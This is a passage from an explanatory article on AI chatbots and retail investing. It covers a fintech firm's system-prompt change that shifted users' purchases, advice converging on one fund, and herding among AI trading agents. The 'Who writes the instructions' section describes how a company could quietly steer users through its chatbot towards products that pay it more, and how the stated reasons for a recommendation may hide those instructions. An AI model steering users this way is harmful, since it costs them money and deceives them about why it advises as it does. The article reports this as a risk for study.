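A rough calculation suggests that the average gain of 0.43 points is plausible for people with concentrated portfolios, once their whole portfolio reflects the change in their purchases. Suppose an investor's shares have the market's volatility of 16% plus idiosyncratic risk of 20%, for a total volatility of 25.6%. If the market's Sharpe ratio is 0.4, her return loss is 3.8 points. Moving 7.6% of her portfolio into an index fund reduces her volatility to 24.4% and her return loss to 3.4 points, a gain of almost 0.5. An investor with half as much idiosyncratic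 risk would gain less than 0.2.

People who start asking for advice may have just decided to invest more sensibly. The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from a change that users did not choose. In December 2025 Mezzi rewrote the assistant's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot) to encourage it to recommend specific securities, then reversed the change in January.

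| | Before December 2025 | While the new prompt applied | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that recommended buying a specific security | 18% | 33% | 6% |
| Change in funds' share of purchases, in points | | +8 | −8 |

Purchases shifted when the prompt did, and changes in individual users' preferences can't explain that timing, which supports the view that the advice itself changed behaviour. This is uncertain, though, because the experiment covered December, when many people rearrange their investments for tax reasons, and because recommendations fell much further in January than they had risen in December, while funds' share of purchases moved by the same amount both times.

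Users acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended buying something. Investors in Bhattacharya's study, by contrast, hardly followed their free advice. Some of the users would have bought the security anyway, since people often ask about an investment they already have in mind, so 36% overstates the effect of the advice.

Gupta thinks personal detail made the chatbot's advice more persuasive. Mezzi passed each user's holdings to the model, and users more often followed answers that discussed those holdings. Other personal information, such as preferences, had no detectable effect. If he is right, a general chatbot that knows nothing about a user's accounts will be less persuasive.

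The results come from people who chose to use this app and connect their accounts to it. Mezzi supplied the data, and Baldinger worked for the company as an unpaid contractor, though she has no financial interest in it. She and Gupta do not report results on the disposition effect or on whether users traded more, so an assistant that improved people's choice of funds may not have changed those habits.

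Other research suggests that chatbots improve investors' knowledge. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, an article from the business school WashU Olin (2025), reports that ChatGPT appears to be narrowing the gap between institutions and some individuals in understanding earnings calls. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) examines how conversations with language models correct financial misconceptions. Better knowledge does not guarantee better returns, however. Huang and Guenther's readers learned that they should hold winners and sell losers, and changed their behaviour for at least two weeks, but did not earn more.

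### Who writes the instructions

The company behind a chatbot can also influence what users buy. With a few new sentences in its prompt, Mezzi shifted users' purchases towards index funds by about eight percentage points. The same method would work for a product that pays the company more.

Such steering could easily cancel the benefits of advice. If an assistant's diversification advice gained a client the 43 basis points that Baldinger estimates, but the assistant also steered her into funds that charged 43 basis points more, she would be no better off. She would probably not notice, because her portfolio would look better diversified and the extra fee would never appear as a separate charge. Clients of Schwab's automated portfolios had the same difficulty noticing the return they lost on cash.

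A regulator can read an automated manager's model portfolios. A chatbot can be harder to check because its answers vary between users, and the reasons it gives for a recommendation may not mention its instructions. This problem would be worse if users are more likely to follow advice, including bad advice, when it discusses their own holdings.

A company can influence an agent without giving it instructions about products. Barton and colleagues' agents favoured whatever appeared on a list, so whoever chooses the list decides much of what the agents buy. A broker that earned more from some securities could put those at the top.

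### When many investors get the same answer

Advice that is good for one person can cause trouble if millions of people receive it at the same time. In Baldinger's data, 54% of the assistant's recommendations went to one fund, Vanguard's VTI, although it holds only 16% of the assets in its category. Gupta suggests that the models learned this preference from Reddit, where Vanguard's funds are popular.

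This kind of agreement does the market little harm. VTI holds nearly all American shares in proportion to their value, so money flowing into it does not favour one company over another. If someone like Ruth swapped four companies for VTI, she would remove most of her idiosyncratic risk but keep her home bias, because the fund contains no foreign shares. By the earlier calculation, holding 94% of shares at home costs 0.2 to 0.6 points a year, depending on how closely the markets move together.

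Agreement on individual shares is more dangerous. If thousands of people ask which share to buy and the models keep naming companies in the news, the buyers will push up prices that are already high. In Barton and colleagues' first system, where 3,505 agents traded real money in 12 small cryptocurrencies, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within one hour. Their portfolios also grew more alike over the three weeks. All the agents used the same model, and similar instructions and market data may also have made them act alike.

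Using different models may not be enough to prevent this. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) finds a shared bias towards optimism in trading signals from language models that are supposed to be independent. An investor who asks three chatbots about the same share and gets three recommendations to buy therefore has less evidence than three independent opinions would give her.

Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that human traders' use of AI was associated with better-informed trading but lower liquidity, meaning that shares were harder to trade without moving the price. Their data contain more than 1.7 million questions about shares on a large Chinese platform, according to a summary one of the researchers wrote for HEC Paris, a business school. The tone of the answers also matched the shares' abnormal returns on the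 same day. The answers may have moved prices, or the models may have been reacting to the same news as traders.

The effect of AI on retail investors seems to depend on where they use it. David Hirshleifer and colleagues studied two online investor communities. On one, where members publish articles, the spread of AI writing was associated with better-informed retail trading and less disagreement. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for speculative trading, AI use tended to rise after surges in buying, and higher trading volume and volatility followed. AI may have amplified the excitement, or excited investors may have used more AI.

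Outages can help separate these explanations, as they did for Robinhood. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) applies the idea to ChatGPT and attributes herding among retail investors to generative AI. If investors trade less alike while the chatbot is down, the chatbot was probably making them trade alike. But outages usually last only hours, so they mainly affect people who ask and trade on the same day. They provide much less evidence about someone who asks once a year how to invest her retirement savings.

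The effect on prices will also depend on how many people rely on the same model. Klement (2026), in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, describes a simulation by Lo and colleagues that assumes one dominant model has become the standard for most investors. Klement doubts that assumption and expects many smaller models instead. Models that learned from the same text could still recommend the same shares.
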